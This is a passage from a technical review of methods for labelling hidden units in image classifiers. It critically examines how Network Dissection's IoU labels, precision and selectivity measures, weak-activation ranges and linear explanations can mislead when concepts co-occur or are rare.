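| Unit | ADE20K label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 305 | waterfall | 0.057 | 0.000 | mountain | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| 73 | water | 0.041 | 0.052 | bird | 0.002 | 0.080 |
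| 185 | chair | 0.077 | 0.011 | horse | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | 0.000 | bicycle | 0.018 | 0.201 |

The change in unit 305's label resembles the effect of deleting "wheel". "Mountain" has almost the same score on ADE20K and Pascal, but on ADE20K it comes second to "waterfall". On Pascal, "waterfall" scores zero, as it would if Pascal had no annotated waterfalls, so "mountain" becomes the label.

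Scores on a second dataset, Pascal, suggest that unit 383's "bed" label is confounded. On ADE20K, "bed" beats "curtain" by only 0.005. According to the supplement, ADE20K's bedroom photographs show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or animal on a bed and little else. On Pascal, the score for "bed" falls to 0.010 and the score for "curtain" rises slightly. The score for "bed" may have fallen because Pascal's beds look different, but "curtain" is still the safer label.

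Scarcity can't explain the result for unit 185, since chairs appear at similar rates in ADE20K (16.7%) and Pascal (13.5%). The unit must respond to something that ADE20K's chairs have and Pascal's mostly lack, or that other objects in Pascal have much more of. Thin legs are one possibility, since the unit's other label is "horse". Unit 384's washing machines and bicycles might share round shapes. The scores can't confirm these guesses.

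Some of the label changes between datasets could come from units that respond to two unrelated things, one of which shows up in each dataset. The label would then be a partial fit rather than a confounded one. The supplement's argument against this explanation is that only 7 of the 69 units score above 0.04 for both concepts. But a score near zero can mean that the other dataset lacks the word, which weakens the argument. Nine of the 69 units have the Pascal label "bus", and all nine score exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20K, where the word for a bus is "autobus". The results show that many labels depend on the dataset, but not how often a co-occurring concept is the cause.

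The same word can also stand for different concepts in different datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers to find the direction in the network's activations that best corresponds to each of 32 concepts, once on ADE20K and once on Pascal. Both versions predicted the concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same word was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Evidently, a classifier can find rocks in ADE20K using quite different cues from those that work in Pascal.

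Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probing dataset that resembles the training data. In the supplement, they suggest measuring the resemblance by retraining the network's final layer on the probing images to reproduce the original predictions. This achieved 75.7% accuracy with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20K is the better match. A close match helps describe what a unit does on the images it will usually process. But it also preserves the training data's co-occurrences, so a concept that often appears alongside the one the unit responds to can still win the label.

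### What happens when concepts are correlated in training

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) reports experiments on concept bottleneck models, where the concept each output is meant to encode is known. Such a model first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then uses those predictions to choose a class. Each output is assigned a concept before training and learns to predict it from human labels, whereas Network Dissection labels units after training.

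They generated images containing two to four simple 3D shapes from a set of six, with random sizes, colours and materials. This let them control how often two shapes appeared together. They trained the concept outputs on 10,000 such images and tested them on images where the shapes were uncorrelated.

For one pair, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a faceted ball), they varied the correlation from 0 to 1. The torus output remained accurate throughout. The icosphere output began to fail when the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. They then trained models with a perfect correlation for each possible pair:

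| Perfectly correlated pair | Accuracy on the first shape | Accuracy on the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

In the first two rows, the network learned the torus and used it in place of the other shape. The low accuracies are close to what pure substitution would produce. If images with two, three and four different shapes are equally common, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of images, so an "icosphere" output that detected only the torus would be right about 44% of the time. In the last two rows, neither output is reliable, and the network seems to have learned a mixture. The network still learned cones and tori in most pairings, probably because their shapes are distinctive and easy to learn.

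For a model trained at a correlation of 0.89 on half of the data, accuracy on an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal that the icosphere output was faulty. Removing the icosphere from the images revealed the fault, and so did comparing accuracy on images that contained both shapes or neither with accuracy on images that contained only one.

Images that show only one concept of a pair can be very rare in real datasets. In a collection of German traffic signs, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" always appear together because they belong to the same sign. Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts for this dataset, which gives 903 pairs. Only 18 of those pairs had enough variety for the comparison, even though it required only one positive and one negative example of each concept in each group. In a dataset of bird photographs, where more pairs could be compared,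 accuracy on images with only one concept of a pair fell as the correlation between the two concepts rose.

These findings apply to Network Dissection only by analogy, because units inside an ordinary classifier are not assigned concepts. These units also have no training signal that pushes them towards "icosphere" and away from "torus", so there is even less reason to expect them to separate concepts that always appear together. The problem with the test data carries over directly, since the torus-driven output would score well for "icosphere" on a probing dataset with the same correlations.

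### Does open-vocabulary annotation help?

Later work replaces human outlines with open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model outlines whatever concepts the user types in. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built a labelling method that uses these outlines and still chooses the label with the highest IoU. The user can inspect the result, add words and run the search again.

Adding concepts to the vocabulary can help when the right word is missing. One unit in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label. Methods using the original vocabulary produced related concepts such as "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new words appeared in the label and the IoU rose. For the bird classifier, they could use bird species, colours and body parts instead of ADE20K concepts such as pool tables. Participants in a user study rated the relevance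 of the resulting labels at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for labels from ADE20K. However, this approach depends on someone thinking of the right word, and a higher IoU shows that the new label overlaps better with the unit's activations, not that the concept causes them.

Open-vocabulary annotation doesn't remove the confound. La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on human outlines with those based on the segmentation model's outlines, using the same units and images. For the highest activations, only 56% of the concepts in the labels matched. Some mismatches were near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player". But 8% of all the concepts were mismatched with one that appeared in over 75% of the images activating the unit, and another 17% with one that appeared in over half. The first group includes "traffic light" and "road". La Rosa and Gilpin classify this pair as a difference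 in granularity, but a traffic light isn't a kind of road or a part of one. It seems more likely that the two concepts appear together and that a small change in the outlines determined which one won the label.

The format of the masks also affects the result. Within each list of concepts, the segmentation model assigns every pixel to only one concept, so if "wheel" and "car" are on the same list, no pixel can count as both. In the invented dataset, assigning all wheel pixels to "wheel" would leave the unit with only 300 active pixels on "car", and the IoU for "car" would fall from 0.12 to below 0.01. Assigning them to "car" would leave "wheel" with no pixels. The segmentation model makes this assignment without any information about the unit. If the concepts are on separate lists, their masks can overlap.

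Segmentation models can also introduce errors. The one that La Rosa and Gilpin used often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Such models learn from photographs in which wheels appear with cars and cars appear with streets, so they may rely on these co-occurrences when outlining objects. Finding out how the unit would respond to a wheel without a car requires different or edited photographs, not just new outlines on the same ones.

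## Do units labelled as object detectors detect the object in whole images?

An easier test than editing photographs is to sort existing ones by subject and count how often a unit fires on each kind. If "bus" is a good label for a unit, strong activations should be common in photographs of buses and rare elsewhere. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale and colleagues applied this test to units that other researchers' criteria would class as object detectors, and concluded that none of them were. Some of their evidence is strong, but their most striking figure mainly reflects how rare each object is in the test images.

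### Several measures of the same units

Gale and colleagues ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They analysed 233 units in conv5 and 4,977 in fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers after it. A fully connected unit produces one number per image, so it has no activation map and Network Dissection can't label it.

The first measure, top-image precision, is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. It is like activation coverage, but it counts images instead of pixels and covers only the unit's highest activations. A 2015 study of scene classifiers called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75, though in that study human raters judged what the images had in common.

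Class-conditional mean activation selectivity compares a unit's average activation on a class, $\mu_A$, with its average on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The index is 0 when a unit's average activation is the same for images inside and outside the class, and 1 when only images in the class activate the unit. Morcos and colleagues used it in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), and warned that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Gale and colleagues point out that the score can also be misleadingly high. Many units give zero for most images, which makes $\mu_{\neg A}$, the average outside the class, tiny, so a unit that fired on only one image would get a perfect score. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the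 images that activated it most was "orangutan".

Informedness is $h - f$, where $h$ is the share of a class's images that activate the unit above a threshold (concept coverage, counted in images) and $f$ is the share of all other images that do. A unit's maximum informedness is its highest value over all classes and thresholds.

The measures disagreed badly. In fc7, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers responded to every image of one class more strongly than to every other image. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activated a unit more strongly than any image from another class did. The highest share for any unit was 8%. One odd photograph among more than 700,000 can drastically lower this score, but a version that allowed 5% errors gave similar results.

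Gale and colleagues generated synthetic images that strongly activate each unit and asked volunteers whether the images showed a common object. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 4.3% of conv5 units, compared with 59.3% of output units, which are trained to identify classes. People saw dogs in the synthetic images for one conv5 unit, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

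### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 scores highly as a Monarch butterfly detector on two measures, but it doesn't respond to every Monarch. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Its selectivity index of 0.92 means that its average activation is 24 times higher for Monarchs than for other images. However, its activations for the 1,241 Monarch photographs are spread over its whole range, and 72 of the photographs (5.8%) give an activation of zero. AlexNet still classified those 72 correctly, so it must have relied on other units.

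Gale and colleagues also object that only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs lie above the top-60 threshold, a concept coverage of about 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfect detector could place only 60 Monarchs above that threshold, which is also about 5%.

A lower threshold finds more butterflies, but it also lets in other images. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the corresponding threshold are not Monarchs. This makes the unit sound almost useless, but Monarchs are only one in 581 of the images. With $n$ Monarchs and $N$ other images, the share of strong activations that come from something else is

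$$\frac{fN}{fN + hn}$$

Since 72 Monarch images give zero, $h$ can be at most 0.94. With an informedness of 0.82, $f$ can be at most 0.12. The second row of this table uses those upper limits, and the last column shows the result if Monarchs and other images were equally common.

| Threshold | Monarchs above it | Other images above it | Share that are not Monarchs | Same share with equal numbers |
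|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 59 (4.8%) | 1 | 1.7% | 0.003% |
| Maximum informedness | 1,169 (94%) | about 87,900 (12%) | 98.7% | 11% |
| Anything above zero | 1,169 (94%) | about 123,600 (17%) | 99.1% | 15% |

So most of the 99% comes from rarity. There are 580 other images for every Monarch, and the unit is about an eighth as likely to fire on one of them, which still leaves roughly 75 wrong images for every right one. Even a unit that fired on every Monarch and on just 1% of everything else would be wrong 85% of the time. (The published figures don't quite fit together, since an informedness of 0.82 allows at most 98.7%, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

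Rarity doesn't explain why the unit fires on 12% of the other images, which amounts to tens of thousands of photographs. Comparing the 94% with the 12% is more useful for working out what the unit responds to. It suggests a feature that Monarchs nearly always have and many other things also have. The 99% figure is more useful for judging whether an ordinary photograph shows a butterfly when the unit fires, because butterflies are rare in ordinary photographs too. The butterfly unit's balanced accuracy, the measure used earlier for the airplane unit, would be 91% despite the false alarms.

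### Units that Network Dissection labelled "bus"

A second experiment tests Network Dissection more directly, because the butterfly unit never had a Network Dissection label. Gale and colleagues took the units that Zhou and colleagues had identified as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks, all 2014 designs. A VGG-16 trained on Places365 had 7 of these units, a GoogLeNet trained on Places365 had 17, and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had 25. The test set had 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three of those classes are buses (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so 300 of the 100,000 images were bus images. Precision for these units covers the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

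These are the units that Gale and colleagues selected as having the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each network:

| Network | IoU for "bus" | Mean activation on buses | Mean activation on other images | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet (Places365) | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 (Places365) | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

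All three units respond more strongly to buses on average, but the 100 images that most activate the first unit include no buses. The other two are clearly related to buses, since their top 100 images contain 27 and 53 buses, while 100 random images would contain 0.3 on average. None of the 49 units has a precision above 0.58.

Among the bus units in VGG-16, a higher IoU goes with a higher precision. The two units with an IoU of 0.15 have precisions of 0.45 and 0.53, and the two with an IoU of 0.04 have precisions of 0.12 and 0.08. The ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet doesn't follow this pattern. Its unit with the highest IoU has a precision of zero, and its unit with the highest precision, 0.58, has an IoU of only 0.08. IoU therefore doesn't reliably identify even the best bus unit in a network.

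Gale and colleagues also looked at the four example pictures that the Network Dissection website shows for each unit. According to their tables, 20 of the 49 "bus" units, including the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet unit with the highest IoU, had no bus in any of the four. This suggests that the labels don't fail only because the study switched from Broden to ImageNet photographs, though many labels do change when the probing dataset does.

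Gale and colleagues conclude that some hidden units respond strongly to unknown features that are weakly correlated with an object category. For a "bus" unit, the feature might be a row of windows or a large flat side. The label would then be confounded, but a partial fit would produce similar counts. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find what buses share with the other images that strongly activate the unit.

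### How selective must a detector be?

One reasonable objection to this test is that ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background may be labelled only as a traffic light. Some of the 47 "non-bus" images at the top of the VGG-16 unit's range could well contain buses. But it's unlikely that unlabelled buses fill the other GoogLeNet unit's top 100 when none of the 300 labelled bus images appears there, and even less likely that tens of thousands of ImageNet photographs contain unlabelled Monarchs.

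Another objection is that Network Dissection scores units on pixels, not whole images, so a unit can overlap with buses on the pixels where it fires without being a good way to sort photographs. This is true, but the pixel scores were low too. If the mask and the annotated buses cover equal areas, IoUs of 0.11, 0.17 and 0.15 correspond to activation coverages of 20%, 29% and 26%. Someone who had done this calculation wouldn't have expected buses in most of a unit's top images. The whole-image results for the Places-trained units therefore conflict with the word "detector", but are compatible with the units' IoUs.

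The word "detector" has no agreed meaning. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), cite five earlier papers to show that class selectivity is measured in various ways, and they chose their own index partly because it was easy to compute and differentiable. Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of standard is "a terminological point". They say the strictest standard could reserve the term for units that separate a class perfectly. A more lenient one would require some threshold at which a unit's hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. They allow that an even lower standard might be defensible, but think that finding 8% of a class before the first error is too little.

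The lenient standard is sensible, but whether the butterfly unit meets it depends on how one counts false alarms. If hits must outnumber false alarms, the unit fails, because even at its best threshold false alarms outnumber hits by about 75 to one. If the unit only has to fire on a larger share of Monarchs than of other images, it passes, with 94% against 12%. Adding more Monarchs to the dataset could change the first result without changing the unit. Gale and colleagues are right that "Monarch detector" is a misleading name for a unit that also fires on so many other things, but the 12% is fairer evidence for this than the 99%.

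### Error margins for labels

Later work found the same pattern in a newer network with a different labelling method. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied the 64 units of a fully connected layer in a ResNet50V2 that they had trained to classify ADE20K photographs by scene. They labelled each unit with a method that compares the objects in images that strongly activate the unit with those in images that barely activate it, then searches a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories for the description that best separates the two groups.

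To test the labels, they searched Google Images for each one and measured how often the unit fired on the results (the target images) and on images without the label. They used four thresholds, from any activation above zero to 60% of the unit's maximum, and kept labels for which at least 80% of target images gave some activation. Some of the results were:

| Label | Unit | Target images, above 0 | Other images, above 0 | Other images, above 20% of maximum | Other images, above 40% | Other images, above 60% |
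|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 41 | 88.5% | 16.4% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Crosswalk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Mountain | 43 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 23.1% | 4.3% |

Stricter thresholds remove most of the unwanted activations. They presumably also remove many of the wanted ones, but the tables give the rate for target images only at the lowest threshold. It's therefore unclear how many crosswalks would still activate the crosswalk unit at the 60% threshold.

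How often a unit fires on its target images means little without knowing how often it fires on other images. Unit 43 fires on nearly all images of central reservations (the strips that divide main roads) and nearly all images of mountains, because it fires on nearly everything. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, extended the work and also labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4. These methods gave unit 43 the labels "highways" and "outdoor urban scene", and it fired on 100% and 91% of the matching images. All four labels count as "confirmed", because the rule only requires a unit to fire on 80% of its target images. The "building" label passed too, although on a new set of images the unit fired on 81% of buildings and 73% of everything else, and its activations were not significantly stronger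 for buildings (p = 0.0995).

Comparing how often a unit activates on images of its labelled concept and on other images helps, but it can't separate co-occurring concepts. Unit 1 activated on 89% of "crosswalk" images and 29% of other images. GPT-4 labelled the same unit "street scene", and the rates for that label were 92% and 30%. Some of the non-crosswalk images that activated the unit came from searches for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant", and Dalal and colleagues suggest that other parts of the road may have triggered it.

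Requiring several units to fire together made the labels more exact. One "skyscraper" unit fired on 99.4% of skyscrapers and 54.9% of other images. Four related units all fired together on 80.6% of skyscrapers and 13.1% of other images. This fits Dalal and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the network spreads information about a concept over several units.

They then tested the rates on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images. They paid people to mark which of the labels applied to each image because the existing annotations were too incomplete, which partly answers the objection about unlabelled objects. Some rates fell sharply. For a pair of units labelled "road", the share of non-road images that activated both units fell from 44.6% to 8.5%, perhaps because many of the Google images found under other labels contained roads. But the "field" unit's rate hardly changed (65.3% and 66.2%),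 so missing annotations can't be the whole explanation.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error margins from Google Images hold on ADE20K or are even too pessimistic. Their figures only partly support this. Of 132 comparisons (33 labels at four thresholds), 72 were statistically significant, and some of those showed a higher error rate on ADE20K. At the 40% threshold, 15 of the 33 labels had a higher error rate on ADE20K than on Google Images. The crosswalk unit's error rate rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, yet they list this comparison as confirmed.

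Dalal and colleagues also misinterpret the margins. The "buffet" unit exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they infer that when the unit fires this strongly, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of non-buffet images that activate the unit this strongly, not the share of these activations that come from non-buffet images. Suppose one image in 100 shows a buffet, and the unit passes the threshold on 84% of those, which is the share that activate it at all. Out of 10,000 images, it would pass the threshold on 84 with a buffet and about 1,230 without, so "buffet" would be wrong about 94% of the time. The 12.4% figure would be correct only if about half of all images showed a buffet.

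## What does a unit respond to below its strongest activations?

Network Dissection fits a unit's label to the top 0.5% of its activations and ignores the rest. Two units with the same activation mask have the same IoU for every concept, even if one outputs zero everywhere else and the other also responds to every dog in the dataset, just below its threshold. A high IoU therefore gives no information about the other 99.5% of activations. Many of those may be zero, but the network can use the nonzero ones.

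### A label for each range of activation

La Rosa and colleagues designed their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, to describe the weaker activations as well. They collect all of a unit's non-zero activations over the probing dataset and divide them into five groups with K-Means, an algorithm that puts each value in the group with the nearest average. Activations are single numbers, so each group is a range of values. The mask for a range consists of the pixels where the enlarged activation map falls within that range, and the range's label is the one with the highest IoU for that mask. A label can join up to three concepts with AND, OR and NOT, so a unit's five labels can include up to 15 concepts.

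Clustering was chosen over slices of equal size to keep all of a unit's activations on cars, for example, in one range. Using more than five clusters mostly repeated existing labels, and fewer than 30% were new.

La Rosa and colleagues motivate the method with an experiment in which they labelled 100 units of a ResNet18 using anything from the top 0.5% to the top 50% of activations. As the range widened, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. When they used the same percentages of the lowest activations above zero, they got a different mix of categories. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different activation levels.

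Some of this change could come from mask size alone, since a wider mask raises the score that large concepts get by chance. La Rosa and colleagues reject this explanation because colours and objects have similar average areas but change in opposite directions. However, those areas can only be similar within the images where each concept appears. IoU depends on total area over the dataset, where the average colour covers about 9% of Broden's pixels, while the 584 object classes rarely overlap and so can't average much more than 0.2%. Comparing the top and bottom ranges gives better evidence, because they hold equal shares of the activations.

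### Unspecialised activations

These are the averages for the five activation ranges in the last layer of ResNet18, with ADE20K as the probing dataset. The last row is for labels of the same maximum length fitted only to the top 0.5% of activations.

| Range | IoU | Activation coverage | Concept coverage | Units with unspecialised activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
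| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | not counted |

La Rosa and colleagues call an activation range unspecialised if its label is one of the defaults, mostly combinations of colours, that units of untrained networks also get. They take this to mean that the unit either recognizes nothing specific in that range or actively ignores what is there. Occasionally only the first part of the label is a default and the last part names something else. They call these ranges weakly specialised and suspect that they are a side effect of the clustering. In any given range, at most 3% of the ResNet18 units were weakly specialised.

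Unspecialised activations are the ones near zero, which aren't always the lowest. ResNet18's activations pass through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest range is nearest to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer of DenseNet161 without a ReLU, where activations can be negative. The middle range was unspecialised in 95% of that layer's units, while the lowest and highest ranges were each unspecialised in 5%.

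The default labels score highest in the table, even though they give the least information about the unit. Chance could explain this. If the weakest range covered 34% of all pixels and its label covered 54%, a randomly placed mask would give an activation coverage of 0.54, a concept coverage of 0.34 and an IoU of 0.26. Areas of that size are plausible for the widest range and a combination of three common colours.

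The method's IoU averages 0.15 over the five ranges, almost twice that of the labels for the top 0.5%, but much of the gain comes from the two weakest ranges, as La Rosa and colleagues point out. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, which includes the same experiments, La Rosa (2024) concludes that the method gives better labels in every range. But in the strongest range, which includes the top 0.5%, the IoU rises only from 0.08 to 0.09. Activation coverage improves more, from 0.15 to 0.22, though wider masks are also more likely to overlap by chance.

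### From general to specific concepts

La Rosa and colleagues observed that, in layers with a ReLU, weaker activations tend to match general concepts, such as buildings and sky, while stronger ones match more specific objects. They call this progressive specialisation. Unit 455, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues don't report how many units follow this pattern, so it's unclear how common it is.

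They also observed that weaker activations lie around the objects that stronger activations pick out. Enlarging a coarse activation map would by itself produce some of this pattern. In the earlier example of a single high activation on a wheel, the enlarged map has values between a quarter and half of its peak in a ring of about 1,024 pixels around the mask. The ring mostly covers bodywork and road, so the weaker range could get the label "car" or "road" even though the network produced only one activation, on the wheel.

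Other units seem to match unrelated concepts. The labels for different activation ranges of unit 368 include windmill, closet and amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% matched unrelated concepts somewhere in their ranges. The other 15% or so, which they call highly specialised, matched only related ones. Mu and Andreas, who introduced compositional labels in 2020, found unrelated concepts in 31% of units looking only at the strongest activations.

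The rise from 31% to 85% doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. If each of five labels had an independent 31% chance of combining unrelated concepts, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 = 0.84$$

This calculation is rough because the ranges aren't independent and the thesis leaves default labels out of the judgement. But two ranges can also be unrelated to each other, which gives a unit more ways to fail. Inspecting more labels would still raise the figure considerably. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgement is subjective.

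Unit 368 may also respond to fewer things than its labels suggest. Windmills and Ferris wheels both have spokes, which could explain two of the three labels. If "closet" and "amusement park" are scene labels, they cover whole photographs, so the unit could be responding to anything in those pictures. In their 2026 paper, La Rosa and Gilpin say that such labels express how a range of activations aligns spatially with the annotations. This is a weaker claim than saying that the unit recognizes the concepts, and it fits the evidence better.

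### Do weak activations affect the output?

A unit's weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. La Rosa and colleagues set all activations in one range to zero, in the last layer before the classifier, and counted how many predictions changed. Removing the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions. Removing each of the five ranges in turn, from weakest to strongest, changed 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8%.

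The weaker activations therefore affect predictions. Each strong activation probably has a much larger effect, though, because the top 0.5% changes a similar percentage of predictions with presumably far fewer activations than the weaker ranges contain. A range's effect on predictions also doesn't show that it represents a particular concept. Removing the weakest range changed almost a tenth of predictions, even though 93% of its labels were defaults.

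Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the effect one unit at a time. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the right answer) changed on each ImageNet validation image. The unit's impact on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and calculated what share of its total impact, ignoring sign, came from the highest-ranked ones:

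| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the last group of layers, the top 100 images have about ten times the impact of an average image, but 98% of the impact comes from other images. Even an accurate description based on the top 100 would leave out nearly all the cases where the unit affects the output.

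The table doesn't show what share of the impact Network Dissection's mask accounts for, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images, while Network Dissection ranks individual positions. An image with a low mean activation can still contain a small patch in the top 0.5%, so the mask could account for more of the impact than one would estimate from the 0.2% and 2% rows.

Setting a unit to zero can also exaggerate the importance of its ordinary activations. A unit with an activation of 1 for every image would carry no information about what an image contained, but removing it would shift the output for every image. In the first layer, the impact of removing a unit is spread almost evenly over the dataset. These experiments are good evidence that weak activations influence predictions, but they can't show that weak activations represent anything a label could name.

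### Predicting the activation with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's own method describes the whole range with one formula. A linear explanation predicts a unit's activation on an image $x$ from the probability that each of a few concepts is present:

$$\hat{a}(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

They get the probabilities either from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They use 70% of the probing images to fit weights for thousands of candidate concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then builds a short explanation by repeatedly adding the concept that most raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation by at least 0.02. For ResNet-50, the explanations average between four and five concepts.

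To test an explanation, they give it to a different SigLIP model, which predicts the unit's activation on images that played no part in the fitting. The average correlations with the real activations, for the second-to-last layer, were:

| Method | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 (Places365) |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Linear explanation, class labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
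| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Linear explanations do much better, although the test favours them, since the other two methods never aimed to describe all activations. When Oikarinen and Weng tested the ResNet-50 explanations with a CLIP model instead of SigLIP, the correlation fell to 0.30 for the SigLIP version of linear explanations and to 0.10 for Network Dissection. Using SigLIP for both explaining and testing therefore doesn't account for the advantage. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) later asked people to judge which images from the whole activation range contained the concepts. They also found that linear explanations did best overall for units from two vision models.

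The fit is still poor in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the unit's mean activation. Linear explanations averaged 0.07 and Network Dissection 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the poor fit could come from the explanations, the simulating model or the units themselves, and they believe that much of the problem is that many units have no simple explanation.

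### Confounded labels in the weaker range

Unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 is one of Oikarinen and Weng's main examples. Its strongest activations are for snow, with the largest weights on snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97), but at lower activations many of the images show dogs. Oikarinen and Weng describe these as two distinct roles and note that existing methods miss the dogs. But dogs, sleds and snow often appear together in photographs. The unit might have learned a weak response to dogs because of that association, or it might respond to something that huskies and snow scenes share, such as patches of white. Testing the unit on photographs of dark dogs indoors would help decide between these explanations.

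A weighted sum deals with co-occurring concepts better than the IoU does, because it fits them jointly. Suppose that a unit's activation is 2 when a wheel is present and 0 otherwise, and that wheels appear in 80% of street photographs and 10% of others. If both "wheel" and "street" are available, "wheel" gets a weight of 2 and "street" gets zero. But if "wheel" is missing from the vocabulary, the best weight for "street" is the difference between the unit's average activation in the two kinds of photograph:

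$$2 \times 0.8 - 2 \times 0.1 = 1.4$$

The explanation would then predict new activations fairly well as long as wheels kept appearing in streets, so testing it on held-out images from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the mistake. "Garage" and "bicycle shop" could get positive weights for the same reason, so a unit that responds to one thing would appear to have three roles.

A companion concept can also have a real influence on a unit. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background, with squares more likely to appear on the left. The images that most activated the "square" output were all large squares, with no visible preference for the left. Of six random images for which the output was close to zero, three showed other shapes,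 all on the left. The sample is tiny and the unit is an output rather than a hidden unit, but O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at other strengths of the correlation. Labelling this weaker range "left side" would identify a real influence on the output that the strongest activations didn't show, though the network picked it up only because position was correlated with shape in its training data.

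*DUNE* (2026), which tries to separate the concepts within a unit, starts from the unit's strongest activations but notes that including more activations may capture a wider variety of concepts. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses weak activations to rule concepts out. It compares images that strongly activate a unit with similar images that activate it only weakly. If both sets show cars in streets, neither "car" nor "street" explains the difference, so a more specific feature is the better candidate. The method doesn't have to name what the weak activations represent, but the remaining feature could be one that only co-occurs with the feature driving the unit.

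## Do labels made of several concepts fit better?

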